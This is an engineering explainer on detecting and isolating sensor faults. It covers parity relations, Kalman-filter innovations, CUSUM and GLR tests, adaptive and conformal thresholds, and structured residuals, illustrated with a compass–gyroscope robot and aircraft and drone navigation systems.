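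Engineers can also find relations from recorded data without writing down a model. In *Residual generation for diagnosis of additive faults in linear systems*, Gustafsson (2005) compared model-based relations with ones from principal component analysis, which finds combinations of signals that hardly vary in fault-free data. In a simulation of an F-16's vertical motion, the data-based relations correctly identified a fault in the speed sensor 67 percent of the time, against 72 percent for the model-based ones. The two methods gave the same results for the other five faults. But a combination that was constant in the training data may change when the aircraft enters a new flight condition and cause a false alarm. A change in how the controller behaves can also look like a change in the plant.

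### What noise does to a parity residual

The condition wO = 0 removes the state but does nothing about noise. By the algebra above, the robot's compass has a parity relation of its own:

r = c(2) − 2c(1) + c(0) − Δt² × u(0)

This relation is correct and could in principle reveal a frozen compass without a gyroscope, but it is useless at this window length. At a command of 1 radian per second squared, freezing the compass shifts r by only 0.0004 radians, while noise from a healthy compass gives r a standard deviation of 0.024 radians.

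Gustafsson showed the same problem in a simulated electric motor with sensors for angle and speed. Two residuals, each designed to respond to one of two faults, distinguished the faults clearly when there was no noise. A small amount of measurement noise made the residuals fluctuate so much that Gustafsson described their sensitivity as extremely high.

Gustafsson's remedy is to rescale the residuals using the known noise statistics. If the rows of a matrix W are the chosen relations and S is the covariance matrix of the noise in Y, the normalised residual is

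r̄ = (WSWᵀ)^(−1/2) × W(Y − Hu)

The noise in r̄ has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the size of a fault's effect on r̄ is its *fault-to-noise ratio*, the same measure as the standard deviations in the robot's table. A designer can use this ratio to calculate error rates before building anything. For the motor with a window of two samples, the probability of mistaking one fault for the other was 0.5 percent. Replacing the speed sensor with a cheaper one, with ten times the noise variance, raised this probability to 5 percent. A longer window lowered it again but delayed detection.

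Using more of the readings in a window also makes the check more sensitive. The robot's one-second check uses only the first and last compass readings. Another method is to subtract the running sum of gyroscope readings from each of the 51 compass readings and fit a straight line to the differences. The slope of that line should be zero. Its standard deviation is about 0.0057 radians per second, so a gyroscope bias of 0.1 radians per second shifts it by nearly 18 standard deviations instead of 7.

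Neither improvement makes a compass bias visible for longer than the window. Chow describes another way to use the same relation, which is to take one compass reading at the start, keep adding gyroscope readings to it, and compare the running total with each new compass reading. A compass bias that appears after the start then stays in the residual, but the gyroscope noise accumulates. The standard deviation is 0.026 radians after a minute and 0.17 after an hour, which is enough to hide a compass bias of 0.1. Restarting from a new compass reading removes the accumulated noise, but if the compass is already biased, it also removes the bias from the residual. Chow's third option avoids restarts by continually correcting the running total with a fraction of the residual, which turns the check into a simple observer.

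## How does an observer or Kalman filter reveal a sensor fault?

An *observer* is an algorithm that runs a model of the plant alongside the real plant and corrects the model with each new measurement. One of the simplest is Chow's running total of gyroscope readings, which is moved a little towards the compass reading at every sample. Engineers build observers mainly to give the controller a *state estimate*, a best guess of the plant's state, so many machines already run one. The larger the corrections, the less the sensors agree with the model.

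### Predict, compare, correct

Write ĥ for the robot's estimated heading. At each sample the observer takes three steps:

1. Predict: ĥ⁻(k + 1) = ĥ(k) + Δt × g(k)
2. Compare: ν(k + 1) = c(k + 1) − ĥ⁻(k + 1)
3. Correct: ĥ(k + 1) = ĥ⁻(k + 1) + K × ν(k + 1)

The raised minus sign marks a prediction made before the new compass reading arrives. ν is the residual, and the gain K, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the compass. For a general plant the steps are the same, with matrices:

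x̂⁻(k + 1) = Ax̂(k) + Bu(k)

ν(k + 1) = y(k + 1) − Cx̂⁻(k + 1)

x̂(k + 1) = x̂⁻(k + 1) + Kν(k + 1)

To find the effect of a sensor fault, let e = x − x̂⁻ be the prediction error and w any random disturbance to the plant. Substituting y = Cx + v + f gives

ν(k) = Ce(k) + v(k) + f(k)

e(k + 1) = A(I − KC)e(k) − AK[v(k) + f(k)] + w(k)

The fault f enters the residual at full size. Step 3 then moves the estimate towards the faulty reading, so the prediction error also contains f with a minus sign, which cancels part of the fault in later residuals. The command u appears in neither equation, so if the model is correct, the controller's reaction to a biased compass can't hide the bias from the observer.

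*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) relies on these equations being linear, which makes the residual the sum of what a healthy system would have produced and the fault's contribution. For a given type of fault and starting time, an engineer can calculate the shape of that contribution in advance, leaving only its size unknown. A monitor that looks for these shapes needs only the residuals, so engineers can add it to a machine that already has an observer.

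### What healthy innovations look like

A *Kalman filter* is an observer that calculates its gain from the noise statistics. It keeps track of P, the covariance of the prediction error, and computes

S = CPCᵀ + R

K = PCᵀS⁻¹

where R is the covariance of the measurement noise. For the robot's compass and gyroscope, the gain settles at about 0.04. If the gyroscope's noise were 0.11 radians per second instead of 0.02, the predictions would be less accurate and the gain would settle at 0.2.

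The residual of a Kalman filter is called the *innovation*. When the sensors are healthy and the model is right, innovations have a mean of zero, are uncorrelated from one step to the next and have the covariance S, which the filter has already calculated. In *An innovations approach to fault detection and diagnosis in dynamic systems*, Mehra and Peschon (1971) proposed detecting faults by testing for these properties.

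Different faults violate different properties. A gyroscope bias gives the robot's innovations a nonzero mean, and a compass that becomes noisy makes them larger than S predicts. If the compass freezes while the robot stands still, a test that checks only for large innovations would miss the fault, because the innovations' standard deviation falls to about a seventh of the expected value. Each innovation is also nearly equal to the one before.

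The usual test for large innovations combines them into one number, the *normalised innovation squared*:

q = νᵀS⁻¹ν

With one sensor, q is the square of the innovation, measured in standard deviations. With several, S⁻¹ puts radians and metres on a common scale and accounts for correlations between the innovations. If the noise is Gaussian and there are m measurements, q follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. A fault that shifts the mean innovation by μ raises the mean of q from m to m + μᵀS⁻¹μ. For the robot, a 0.1 radian jump in the compass reading raises the mean from 1 to about 97, which would exceed almost any threshold.

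### How the filter absorbs a fault

The jump has to be caught quickly, however. For the robot's observer, the three steps combine into

ν(k + 1) = (1 − K)ν(k) + [c(k + 1) − c(k) − Δt × g(k)]

A compass bias b that appears suddenly changes the bracket only once, because afterwards both compass readings contain it. From then on the innovation shrinks by a factor of 1 − K at each step, so after k steps the fault contributes

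b(1 − K)ᵏ

With K = 0.2, this is about 0.11b after ten steps, or a fifth of a second. The innovation looks almost normal again because the heading estimate has shifted by most of the bias. The same formula holds for any state modelled as a *random walk*, meaning that its only changes are unpredictable.

The filter absorbs less of the fault if the state tends to return to a known value. Suppose the state is the temperature of an object above its surroundings, and the object loses a tenth of that difference at each step. A thermometer with a constant bias keeps pulling the estimate up, while the model keeps predicting that it will fall. With K still 0.2, the innovation settles at

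b × (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.36b

and stays there for as long as the fault lasts. In general, a constant bias disappears completely from the innovations if the state could be wrong by a constant amount Δx that explains the bias (CΔx = b) and that the model would carry forward unchanged (AΔx = Δx). A wrong heading meets both conditions, because nothing about the robot's motion depends on which way is north.

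Slow drift is the easiest fault for the filter to absorb. A drift of ρ radians per second adds only ρΔt to the innovation at each step, while the correction removes a fraction K of it. The two balance when the innovation reaches ρΔt/K. For a compass drift of 0.001 radians per second and K = 0.2, that is 0.0001 radians, less than a hundredth of the innovation's standard deviation. The innovation stays at that level while the error in the heading estimate keeps growing.

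| Fault | Time since fault began | Shift with K = 0.04 | Shift with K = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass jump of 0.1 rad | First sample | 9.8 | 8.9 |
| Compass jump of 0.1 rad | 0.2 s | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Compass jump of 0.1 rad | 1 s | 1.3 | 0.0001 |
| Compass drift of 0.001 rad/s | Settled | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Gyroscope bias of 0.1 rad/s | Settled | 4.9 | 0.9 |

*Shifts in the mean innovation, in standard deviations and ignoring sign. K = 0.2 assumes the noisier gyroscope.*

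Aircraft navigation has the same problem. Many aircraft use a Kalman filter to combine satellite positions from GPS with data from inertial sensors (gyroscopes and accelerometers). Lee and O'Laughlin's *A Performance Analysis of a Tightly Coupled GPS/Inertial System* simulated a flight in which the error in the measured distance to one satellite grew steadily. When the error grew by 2 metres a second, the innovation rose well beyond its normal range. At 0.2 metres a second or less, the innovation never rose much above one or two standard deviations, because the filter adjusted its estimate of the aircraft's position or velocity to fit the drift.

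Quartararo and Langel (2022), in *Detecting Slowly Accumulating Faults Using a Bank of Cumulative Innovations Monitors*, found that a slowly growing fault can become harder to detect over time. They analysed a GPS fault that made the measured altitude drift slowly away from the true altitude. For some sizes of fault, the probability of detection rose for about 100 seconds and then fell, as the estimate began to follow the false altitude.

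### A reference that the faulty sensor can't move

*An Extension to the Kalman filter for an Improved Detection* (Benazera and Narasimhan) describes the filter as working against fault detection, because every correction shrinks the residual that the detector needs. One remedy is to run a second observer with a much lower gain, used only for monitoring. With K = 0.001, half of a jump in the robot's compass reading would remain in the residual after 14 seconds. Under the 0.001 radians-per-second drift, the residual would settle at 0.02 radians, or 1.5 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 standard deviations in the main filter. But the second observer's heading estimate would be about four times as noisy as the main filter's, and its residuals would be correlated over many seconds, so a test could not treat them as independent.

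Setting the gain to zero gives an *open-loop* reference, which predicts without using the measurements under test. *Real-Time Failure Detection* (Kerr, 1977) used one to look for slow gyroscope drift in an inertial navigation system. The method draws one confidence region around the Kalman estimate and another around the values predicted for a healthy system, and declares a failure when they no longer overlap.

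An open-loop reference has the same weakness as Chow's running total. Its uncertainty grows until the next reset, and resetting it from the Kalman filter copies any error that a fault has already caused in the filter's estimate. *Failure detection in hybrid strapdown-INS/GPS* therefore uses two open-loop references and resets them at different times. The test alternates between them to avoid using one that has just been reset to a faulty estimate.

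Benazera and Narasimhan instead start from the filter's estimate from n steps ago and predict forward to the present without using measurements. They compare this prediction with the latest measurement and the current estimate, and adjust n as the system runs. On a simulated thermostat, this detected a fault almost immediately. But the method required a great deal of computation for systems with many variables, and its results were misleading when the model was uncertain and the sensors were precise. They did not include it in their own diagnosis software.

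### Averaging over a window

Averaging the innovations can reveal a shift too small to detect in any one of them. Healthy innovations are uncorrelated, so the average of N of them has a standard deviation √N times smaller than that of a single innovation, while a lasting shift stays the same size. With K = 0.04, the robot's compass drift shifts each innovation by 0.05 standard deviations. Over 200 seconds, or 10,000 innovations, the average shifts by about 5 of its own standard deviations. By then the heading estimate is 0.2 radians off, so averaging may be too slow to prevent damage.

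Lee and O'Laughlin tested an airliner system that averages innovations over 2.5, 10 and 30 minutes. The system detected an error growing at 0.1 metres a second after about 25 minutes, when the measured distance to the satellite was about 150 metres wrong. *Integrated inertial/GPS navigation system*, a patent by the system's inventor, Diesel, describes a version that uses residuals from the past two hours to catch slow drifts in satellite clocks. The system adds GPS corrections to the output of the inertial solution rather than feeding them back into it, so a contaminated correction does not corrupt the inertial solution.

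Quartararo and Langel add up the normalised squares of the innovations instead of averaging the innovations themselves. Squaring discards the sign, so the sum is less sensitive than an average to a small steady shift, but it can also catch a fault that changes direction. They found that when the sum runs from the start of the flight, an error of only 4 percent in the assumed noise covariance could change the false alarm rate by a factor of 100 or more, and the effect grew as the sum got longer. The innovations from before the fault also added so much random variation that a fault the test would catch early in the flight could go unnoticed later.

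They therefore ran 60 sums at once, over windows from 10 seconds to 10 minutes, along with a test of the latest innovation alone. In simulations with high-quality inertial sensors, the error in the false altitude grew slowly at first and would have reached 750 metres after ten minutes. The set of windows detected the fault in 99 percent of runs within about a minute, when the error was 8 or 9 metres. At any one time, the single-innovation test detected it in at most 19 percent of runs, and the sum from the start of the flight in at most 48 percent. The set of windows detected a smaller fault, which reached 250 metres after ten minutes, in only 8 percent of runs.

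### Estimating the bias

Another remedy is to add the fault to the state, so that the filter estimates it. Let β̂ be the estimated gyroscope bias. The robot's prediction becomes

ĥ⁻(k + 1) = ĥ(k) + Δt × [g(k) − β̂(k)]

and the correction adjusts both estimates:

ĥ(k + 1) = ĥ⁻(k + 1) + K₁ν(k + 1)

β̂(k + 1) = β̂(k) − K₂ν(k + 1)

If the gyroscope reads too high, the predicted heading exceeds the compass reading, the innovations become negative, and β̂ rises until it matches the bias and the innovations average zero again. The innovations then no longer reveal the fault, but an engineer can still find it by checking β̂. The filter also removes the effect of the bias from the heading estimate, so the same calculation accommodates the fault.

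No sensor measures the bias directly. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the open-source autopilot's manual, explains that the filter tracks how errors in different states are correlated. The filter can therefore use a GPS position to correct its estimate of the gyroscope bias as well as the position. Kerr also included gyroscope drift in the state, so a failure showed up as a drift estimate too far from its healthy value.

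This works only if some other measurement separates the fault from the rest of the state. Adding a compass bias to the robot's state would not help, because the compass measures only the sum of heading and bias, and the gyroscope measures only changes in heading. PX4, another open-source autopilot, estimates barometer drift by comparing the barometer's height with satellite height, when available. If the satellite height is wrong, the barometer correction will be wrong too.

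A filter with a bias state can also attribute a fault to the wrong sensor. If the robot's compass drifts by 0.001 radians per second, the filter attributes the drift to a gyroscope bias of −0.001 radians per second. The innovations return to zero, the heading estimate follows the faulty compass, and the filter wrongly corrects the healthy gyroscope. Limiting the bias estimate to plausible values helps if the false bias is large. PX4's manual recommends replacing or insulating a gyroscope whose bias changes by more than 3 degrees per second during warm-up, but the false bias here is only 0.06 degrees per second.

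### Ignoring disturbances

A disturbance to the plant can also make the innovation large when every sensor is healthy. An *unknown-input observer* avoids this by making the residual independent of certain disturbances, however large they are.

The compass–gyroscope observer is a simple example of a residual that disturbances don't affect, because the kinematic relation behind it holds even when someone pushes the robot. For more complicated plants, Isermann's *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2004) describes a change of variables that leaves only the faults in the residual. Gustafsson showed that such a residual always exists if there are more measurements than independent disturbances and the window is long enough. But cancelling a disturbance also cancels any fault that acts on the plant in the same way, which is why the compass–gyroscope observer can't detect a weak motor.

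Isermann warns that the method requires precise knowledge of all the matrices in the model. Errors in them let some of the disturbance back into the residual. Chen's doctoral thesis on this problem, *Robust Residual Generation for Model-Based Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (1995), calls robustness to modelling errors a prerequisite for successful diagnosis.

### The link to parity relations

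In the robot's innovation equation, the term in brackets is the one-step parity relation between compass and gyroscope. The innovation is therefore a weighted sum of parity residuals, with less weight on older ones. The last five or so samples dominate the sum when K = 0.2, and the last 25 when K = 0.04.

Gustafsson proved a general version for a window of readings Y = Ox + Hu + faults + noise. An unbiased linear filter estimates the state at the start of the window as x̂ = G(Y − Hu), where GO = I. Subtracting the readings it predicts from the actual ones leaves

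Y − Hu − Ox̂ = (I − OG)(Y − Hu)

Since (I − OG)O = O − O = 0, the unknown state cancels, and every row of I − OG is a parity relation. The filter yields as many independent relations as the parity method for the same window, so Gustafsson treats the two designs as roughly equivalent.

Replacing parity relations with a filter can't reveal a fault that is undetectable with the given sensors and model. In practice, a Kalman filter differs in that it weights the readings by their noise automatically and doesn't need to store a window of past data. Isermann considers parity equations simpler to design and implement than unknown-input observers, with approximately the same results.

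### Innovation gates on today's robots

Filtering is still a standard way for robots to estimate their state, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) covers the Kalman filter and its extensions. PX4 uses an *extended Kalman filter*, which handles nonlinear motion by approximating it with a linear model around the current estimate. The filter's 24 state values include biases for the gyroscopes, accelerometers and magnetometer.

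The filter checks each innovation against a *gate*, a limit set as a number of standard deviations. If the innovation exceeds the gate, the filter doesn't use that measurement. The software logs the result as a test ratio, where 1 is the limit. According to ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, ratios below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors.

A gate prevents a filter from quickly absorbing a large jump. If the robot's filter had a gate of three standard deviations, it would reject readings from a compass that had jumped by 0.1 radians, and the innovation would stay near 0.1 instead of fading. But without compass corrections, the filter's uncertainty about the heading would keep growing, and so would S. After about two minutes, 0.1 radians would be less than three standard deviations. The filter would then accept the biased readings, with a high gain because its prediction had become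 uncertain.

If the PX4 autopilot has rejected a sensor for long enough, it may reset its estimate to match that sensor. When a range finder that measures height above the ground is the active height source, PX4 resets the height after 5 seconds of inconsistent readings. If other height sources are available, it declares the range finder faulty instead. A reset corrects an estimate that has gone wrong, but it is dangerous if the sensor is faulty. PX4's default mode for satellite navigation assumes that the receiver is generally reliable, and according to the manual, turning on a faulty receiver in mid-flight can reset the vehicle's position estimate to a false value. An alternative mode avoids such resets while the vehicle has another source of position or velocity.

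Gates offer little protection against slow drift, because they test one innovation at a time. PX4 has additional checks for particular faults. If a range finder isn't the main height source, PX4 checks it with a kinematic parity relation, comparing the rate of change of its readings with the estimated vertical speed. PX4 can also run several filters with different sensors and compare their consistency. None of these checks helps if the satellite position is already wrong when the vehicle starts up, because the filter has no earlier estimate to compare it with, so the operator has to notice that the vehicle is in the wrong place on the map.

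## How large must a residual be before it counts as a fault?

A gate of three standard deviations rejects about one healthy reading in 370 if the residuals are Gaussian. At 50 readings a second, that is about one every seven seconds, which does little harm if the filter only skips the reading. A monitor that switched off a sensor after a single rejection would disable a healthy one within seconds, so declaring a fault needs a stricter rule.

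Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real faults. If a fault shifts the residual permanently, noise will eventually carry it over any threshold, so missing a fault usually means detecting it too late. Chow's doctoral thesis describes this tradeoff as unavoidable, because a monitor that responds quickly to faults also responds to noise. Chow tried to find the best balance by assigning penalties to errors and delay, but the optimal rule was impossible to compute, so Chow designed approximations. The more common approach, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reviews, is to fix the average time between false alarms and then minimize the delay.

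### One sample at a time

Suppose that when the sensors are healthy, a residual r has a standard deviation of 1 and its noise is Gaussian and independent from sample to sample. Suppose also that the operator accepts one false alarm an hour, which at 50 Hz is one in 180,000 samples. The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever |r| exceeds a threshold λ. Setting the probability of a false alarm on each sample to 1/180,000 gives λ ≈ 4.5.

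If a fault then shifts r by one standard deviation, the noise still has to supply the other 3.5 needed to cross the threshold. That happens about once in 5,000 samples, so the average delay is 100 seconds. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, the average delay is 54 minutes, which is almost as long as the average wait for a false alarm. A shift of five standard deviations takes only one or two samples to detect, so a more elaborate rule would barely improve on this one for large faults.

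### Wald's sequential test

A lasting fault pushes every sample the same way and noise does not, so adding samples together helps. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this without fixing the number of samples in advance. Each sample contributes its *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better the sample fits "faulty" than "healthy":

s(k) = ln[p₁(r(k)) / p₀(r(k))]

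Here p₀ and p₁ are the probability densities of the residual without and with the fault. For a Gaussian residual that the fault shifts by b standard deviations, this becomes

s(k) = b × (r(k) − b/2)

which is negative on average for a healthy sensor and positive on average for a faulty one. The *sequential probability ratio test* then runs as follows:

1. Start a sum at zero and add s(k) for each new sample.
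2. If the sum reaches ln(1/α), stop and declare a fault.
3. If the sum falls to −ln(1/β), stop and declare the sensor healthy.
4. Otherwise, take another sample.

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) states that these limits keep the probability of a false alarm below α and that of a missed fault below β. With α and β both set to 0.001 and b = 1, the test needs about 15 samples on average, while a fixed-sample test needs 38. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for independent samples, no test with the same error probabilities needs fewer samples on average.

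### Page's cumulative sum

Wald's test assumes that the sensor is either healthy or faulty throughout, but a sensor can fail after hours of good service. If the sum had been falling all that time, a new fault would have to cancel hours of healthy evidence before it showed. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed restarting the test each time it finds the sensor healthy. With the lower limit at zero, the whole procedure is one line:

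g(k) = max(0, g(k − 1) + s(k))

The monitor raises an alarm when g reaches λ. This is the *cumulative sum* algorithm, or CUSUM. For b = 1, it adds r − 0.5 at each sample, replaces any negative total with zero and raises an alarm when the total reaches about 10.9. A second sum using −r detects shifts in the other direction. The last time the sum left zero is an estimate of when the fault began. The aircraft voter's counter is a crude CUSUM that records only whether each reading is within tolerance.

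Basseville and Nikiforov (1993), in *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, give a formula for the delay that holds when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ ln(T) / (b²/2)

T is the average number of samples between false alarms. With T = 180,000 and b = 1, the delay is ln(180,000)/½, or 24 samples (about half a second). With b = 0.1, it is 48 seconds. Siegmund's more accurate approximation, given in Basseville and Nikiforov's book, puts the delay at 21 samples for b = 1 and 23 seconds for b = 0.1. These figures are for a single sum. With both sums running at a combined rate of one false alarm an hour, the delays are 22 samples and 26 seconds.

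| Shift in the residual (standard deviations) | Single-sample threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 min | 26 s |
| 0.5 | 12 min | 1.6 s |
| 1 | 100 s | 0.44 s |
| 2 | 3.6 s | 0.12 s |

*Average delay when each rule watches both directions and gives one false alarm an hour. Each CUSUM is tuned to the shift in its row.*

Because of the logarithm in the formula, CUSUM's delay grows slowly as false alarms become rarer. Cutting false alarms to one in a thousand hours adds only about 14 samples to its delay for a shift of one standard deviation, but raises the single-sample rule's delay for the same shift from 100 seconds to about eight hours.

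### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case average delay. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) defines this as the longest average delay over all possible healthy readings before the fault. For CUSUM, the worst case is a fault that begins when the sum is at zero. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Lorden proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay as false alarms become rare, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by this measure.

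The proofs assume that samples are independent and that the designer knows the residual's distribution before and after the fault. Designers rarely know the distribution after the fault, because nobody knows in advance how large a bias will be. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation takes about 16 minutes to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, while one tuned to the smaller shift takes 26 seconds. The CUSUM tuned to the smaller shift detects a shift of one standard deviation in 1.6 seconds instead of 0.44. Tuning for too small a shift therefore adds much less delay than tuning for too large a one, so a designer who is unsure of the size should choose a low estimate.

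Simpler ways of accumulating evidence also come fairly close to the optimum. In results that Basseville and Nikiforov collect, testing the average of each successive block of samples takes about 50 percent longer than CUSUM to detect a fault when false alarms are rare. An exponentially weighted moving average takes 23 percent longer than the best possible rule. Most of CUSUM's advantage in the table comes from combining evidence across samples, which these simpler methods also do.

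### When the size of the fault is unknown

The *generalised likelihood ratio* (GLR) test estimates the size and starting time of the fault from the data. For a constant shift, it computes

ℓ(k) = the largest value, over all starting times j, of [r(j) + … + r(k)]² / (k − j + 1)

At each new sample, the monitor considers every possible starting time for the fault. For each one, it adds up the residuals since then, squares the sum and divides by the number of residuals added. It raises an alarm if the largest result exceeds a threshold. The starting time that gives the largest result is the estimate of when the fault began, and the average residual since then is the estimate of its size.

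Searching over many possible faults gives noise more chances to resemble one, so the threshold has to be higher than CUSUM's. In Lorden's bound, the main addition to the delay is ln(ln T)/(b²/2), which is about 5 samples for a shift of one standard deviation. The added computation is a bigger problem, because the list of possible starting times keeps growing. Willsky recommends searching only a sliding window of them. The window leaves out the most recent times, which have too few samples after them, and the oldest, because a fault that old should already have triggered an alarm. Lorden and Eisenberger proposed another shortcut in 1973, which replaces the search with two CUSUMs, one tuned to large shifts and the other to small ones.

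Chow (1976), in *Analytical Studies of the Generalized Likelihood Ratio Technique for Failure Detection*, describes versions of this technique that need less computation, for systems with several sensors. One considers only a short list of fault directions, and another also fixes the size of the fault. Both are most sensitive to the faults on the list and may overlook others.

### Drift

A drift doesn't fit the constant-shift formulas, because its size changes while the evidence accumulates. Willsky's version of the GLR test handles this by comparing the residuals with the *signature* of the fault, meaning the pattern that a fault of size 1 would leave in them. If p(i) is the signature and the residuals have unit variance, the test computes

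d = Σ p(i) r(i), a = Σ p(i)², ℓ = d²/a

and estimates the fault's size as d/a. Without a fault, ℓ has an average of 1 for any one starting time. A fault of size f raises the average to 1 + f²a, so a measures how much information the residuals contain about the fault.

For a constant shift, p(i) = 1 and a grows in proportion to the number of samples n. For a steady drift, p(i) = i and a grows roughly as n³/3. Suppose a drift moves the residual by 0.01 standard deviations a second, and the test raises an alarm at the same level of evidence as before, ln(180,000). Detection then takes about 24 seconds, by which time the residual has shifted by 0.24 standard deviations. The single-sample rule takes about two minutes, by which time the shift has reached 1.2 standard deviations. A drift ten times slower takes nearly five times as long to detect, whereas a constant shift ten times smaller takes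 up to a hundred times as long.

This calculation assumes that the drift keeps growing in the residual. When the robot's compass drifts, however, the shift in the Kalman filter's innovations levels off at 0.05 standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to that value would need about 82 seconds to detect the drift, and by then the heading estimate would be off by about 0.08 radians.

A test can detect a fault whose signature does not exactly match the one it was designed for. Willsky reports that tests designed for added biases often also detected changes in a sensor's gain, although the estimated bias size was then meaningless.

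### Why noise rarely sets the threshold

All these delays depend on healthy residuals that average zero and are independent. In practice they usually aren't, because the model is slightly wrong.

Suppose a small model error gives the healthy residual a constant offset of 0.1 standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of that size can't distinguish the offset from a fault, and gives a false alarm every 26 seconds on average. Raising the threshold only postpones the alarms, because a sum that keeps rising will reach any threshold. The designer has to tune the CUSUM to a shift more than twice the largest expected offset, so that the sum falls on average when the sensors are healthy. With this tuning, faults no larger than the model error are very slow to detect or can't be detected at all.

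Correlation between samples causes similar problems. If each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, the variance of a long sum is 19 times what it would be if the samples were independent. The CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation would then give a false alarm every few seconds instead of every hour. To restore the hourly rate, the threshold must rise about sixteenfold, which lengthens the detection delay from 0.44 seconds to roughly 6 seconds. The single-sample rule keeps the same average false-alarm rate, but its false alarms come in clusters.

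The single-sample rule has a different weakness, because it depends on the extreme tail of the noise distribution. If the noise is 10 percent larger than the designer assumed, false alarms come every 9 minutes instead of every hour. Engineers often add a persistence test, which requires the evidence to stay above the threshold for some time. Willsky recommends this test for handling brief events that the model leaves out, but the test doesn't help against a lasting model error.

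### Thresholds that change with the motion

Many model errors grow with the plant's activity. If the robot's gyroscope may read up to 1 percent wrong and the compass readings may arrive up to 0.05 seconds late, a suitable threshold for the one-second compass–gyroscope residual is

λ = 0.065 + 0.01 × |change in heading| + 0.05 × |change in turn rate|

The first term is 4.5 standard deviations of noise, and the others allow for the two errors. The threshold is 0.065 radians on a straight run and rises to 0.095 radians in the first second of a turn at 0.5 radians per second. A frozen compass would produce a residual of 0.5 radians in that second, so the monitor would still detect it. An *adaptive threshold* like this one removes the need for a fixed limit high enough for the sharpest turn.

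*An alternative paradigm of fault diagnosis in dynamic systems* (2022) derives an adaptive threshold for a general linear plant from recorded commands and measurements, together with a bound on the model's error. The threshold falls as a fault makes the residual grow, which makes the test more sensitive. Model error within the bound can't cause a false alarm on its own, but noise can if the residual is already close to the threshold.

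A *bounded-error* or set-based threshold uses assumed limits on the noise as well. The monitor calculates the set of readings a healthy system could produce within those limits and raises an alarm only if the actual reading falls outside it. If the limits are correct, every alarm means a real fault.

The cost is low sensitivity, because the calculation has to allow for every error pointing the same way at once. Suppose neither of the robot's sensors ever has noise above three standard deviations. The one-second residual could then reach

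2 × 0.03 + 50 × 0.02 × 0.06 = 0.12 radians

compared with 0.043 for three standard deviations of the residual itself. Over ten seconds the figures are 0.66 and 0.05. A longer window doesn't help here as it does with random noise. A gyroscope bias of 0.05 radians per second could always be noise within the limits, so this check can never be certain of a fault that small, however long it waits.

### Calibrating on healthy data

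*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold from recorded healthy runs, without requiring a noise distribution or a bound on model error. An engineer computes a fault score for each of n healthy runs and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, that is the 95th smallest score. If the next healthy run is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that all orderings of the runs are equally likely, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks. The probability of a false alarm on that run is therefore at most 5 percent.

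*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applies this to robots controlled by neural networks. It calibrates a threshold that varies during a run, so that at most a fraction α of successful runs trigger any alarm. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) builds a similar threshold from each healthy run's largest deviation from the average run, but it omits the correction from n to n + 1 and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

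Limiting the percentage of runs with a false alarm is different from limiting the number of false alarms per hour. If runs last an hour and alarms are independent, a 5 percent limit per run corresponds to about one false alarm every 20 hours. An average of one an hour would produce at least one false alarm in 63 percent of runs. Strict limits also need a lot of data, since allowing only one false alarm in 180,000 scores requires at least 179,999 scores from healthy operation, and consecutive samples from one run are too strongly correlated to count separately.

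The guarantee also depends on the alarm rule. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (2025) computes a set of plausible labels for each reading and declares a fault if the set contains any fault label. Its proof only limits how often the set leaves out the true label. A healthy reading whose set contains both "normal" and "fault" would cause a false alarm that the proof doesn't cover. The proof supports a stricter rule, which raises an alarm only when "normal" is missing from the set.

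Exchangeability fails when conditions change, for example if the robot moves to a rougher floor after calibration. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) addresses this problem for sensors that count pedestrians, since foot traffic changes with the seasons. Its score adds the normalised squared innovation to a penalty for counts that violate conservation of people. The method keeps adjusting α according to the observed error rate to follow the seasons, and the paper describes the original guarantee as an idealised target.

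Calibration on healthy runs limits false alarms but not missed faults. It also depends on the runs really being healthy. If the robot's gyroscope already had a bias of 0.05 radians per second when the engineer recorded them, every one-second residual would contain that error, and a threshold set above those residuals would not flag the bias.

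## Which sensor is at fault, and which faults cannot be found?

An alarm on the robot's compass–gyroscope residual shows that one of the two sensors is faulty, but not which one. To isolate the fault, an engineer needs several residuals that respond to different sensors. Even then, some faults produce exactly the same readings as other faults or as a healthy robot, and no processing of those readings can distinguish them.

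### Patterns of alarms

One approach is to design each residual so that a chosen fault has no effect on it. Engineers call the result a set of *structured residuals*. If the software also uses the commands to the motors, the robot can have three:

- The compass–gyroscope residual is the same one-second check as before.
- The gyroscope–motor residual compares the change in the gyroscope reading over one second with the change that the commands should have caused.
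- The compass–motor residual uses three compass readings taken one second apart to work out how much the turn rate changed, and compares that with the commands.

Each fault triggers a different combination of alarms, shown here as 1 for an alarm and 0 for none:

| Residual | Compass fault | Gyroscope fault | Motor fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass–gyroscope | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gyroscope–motor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
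| Compass–motor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

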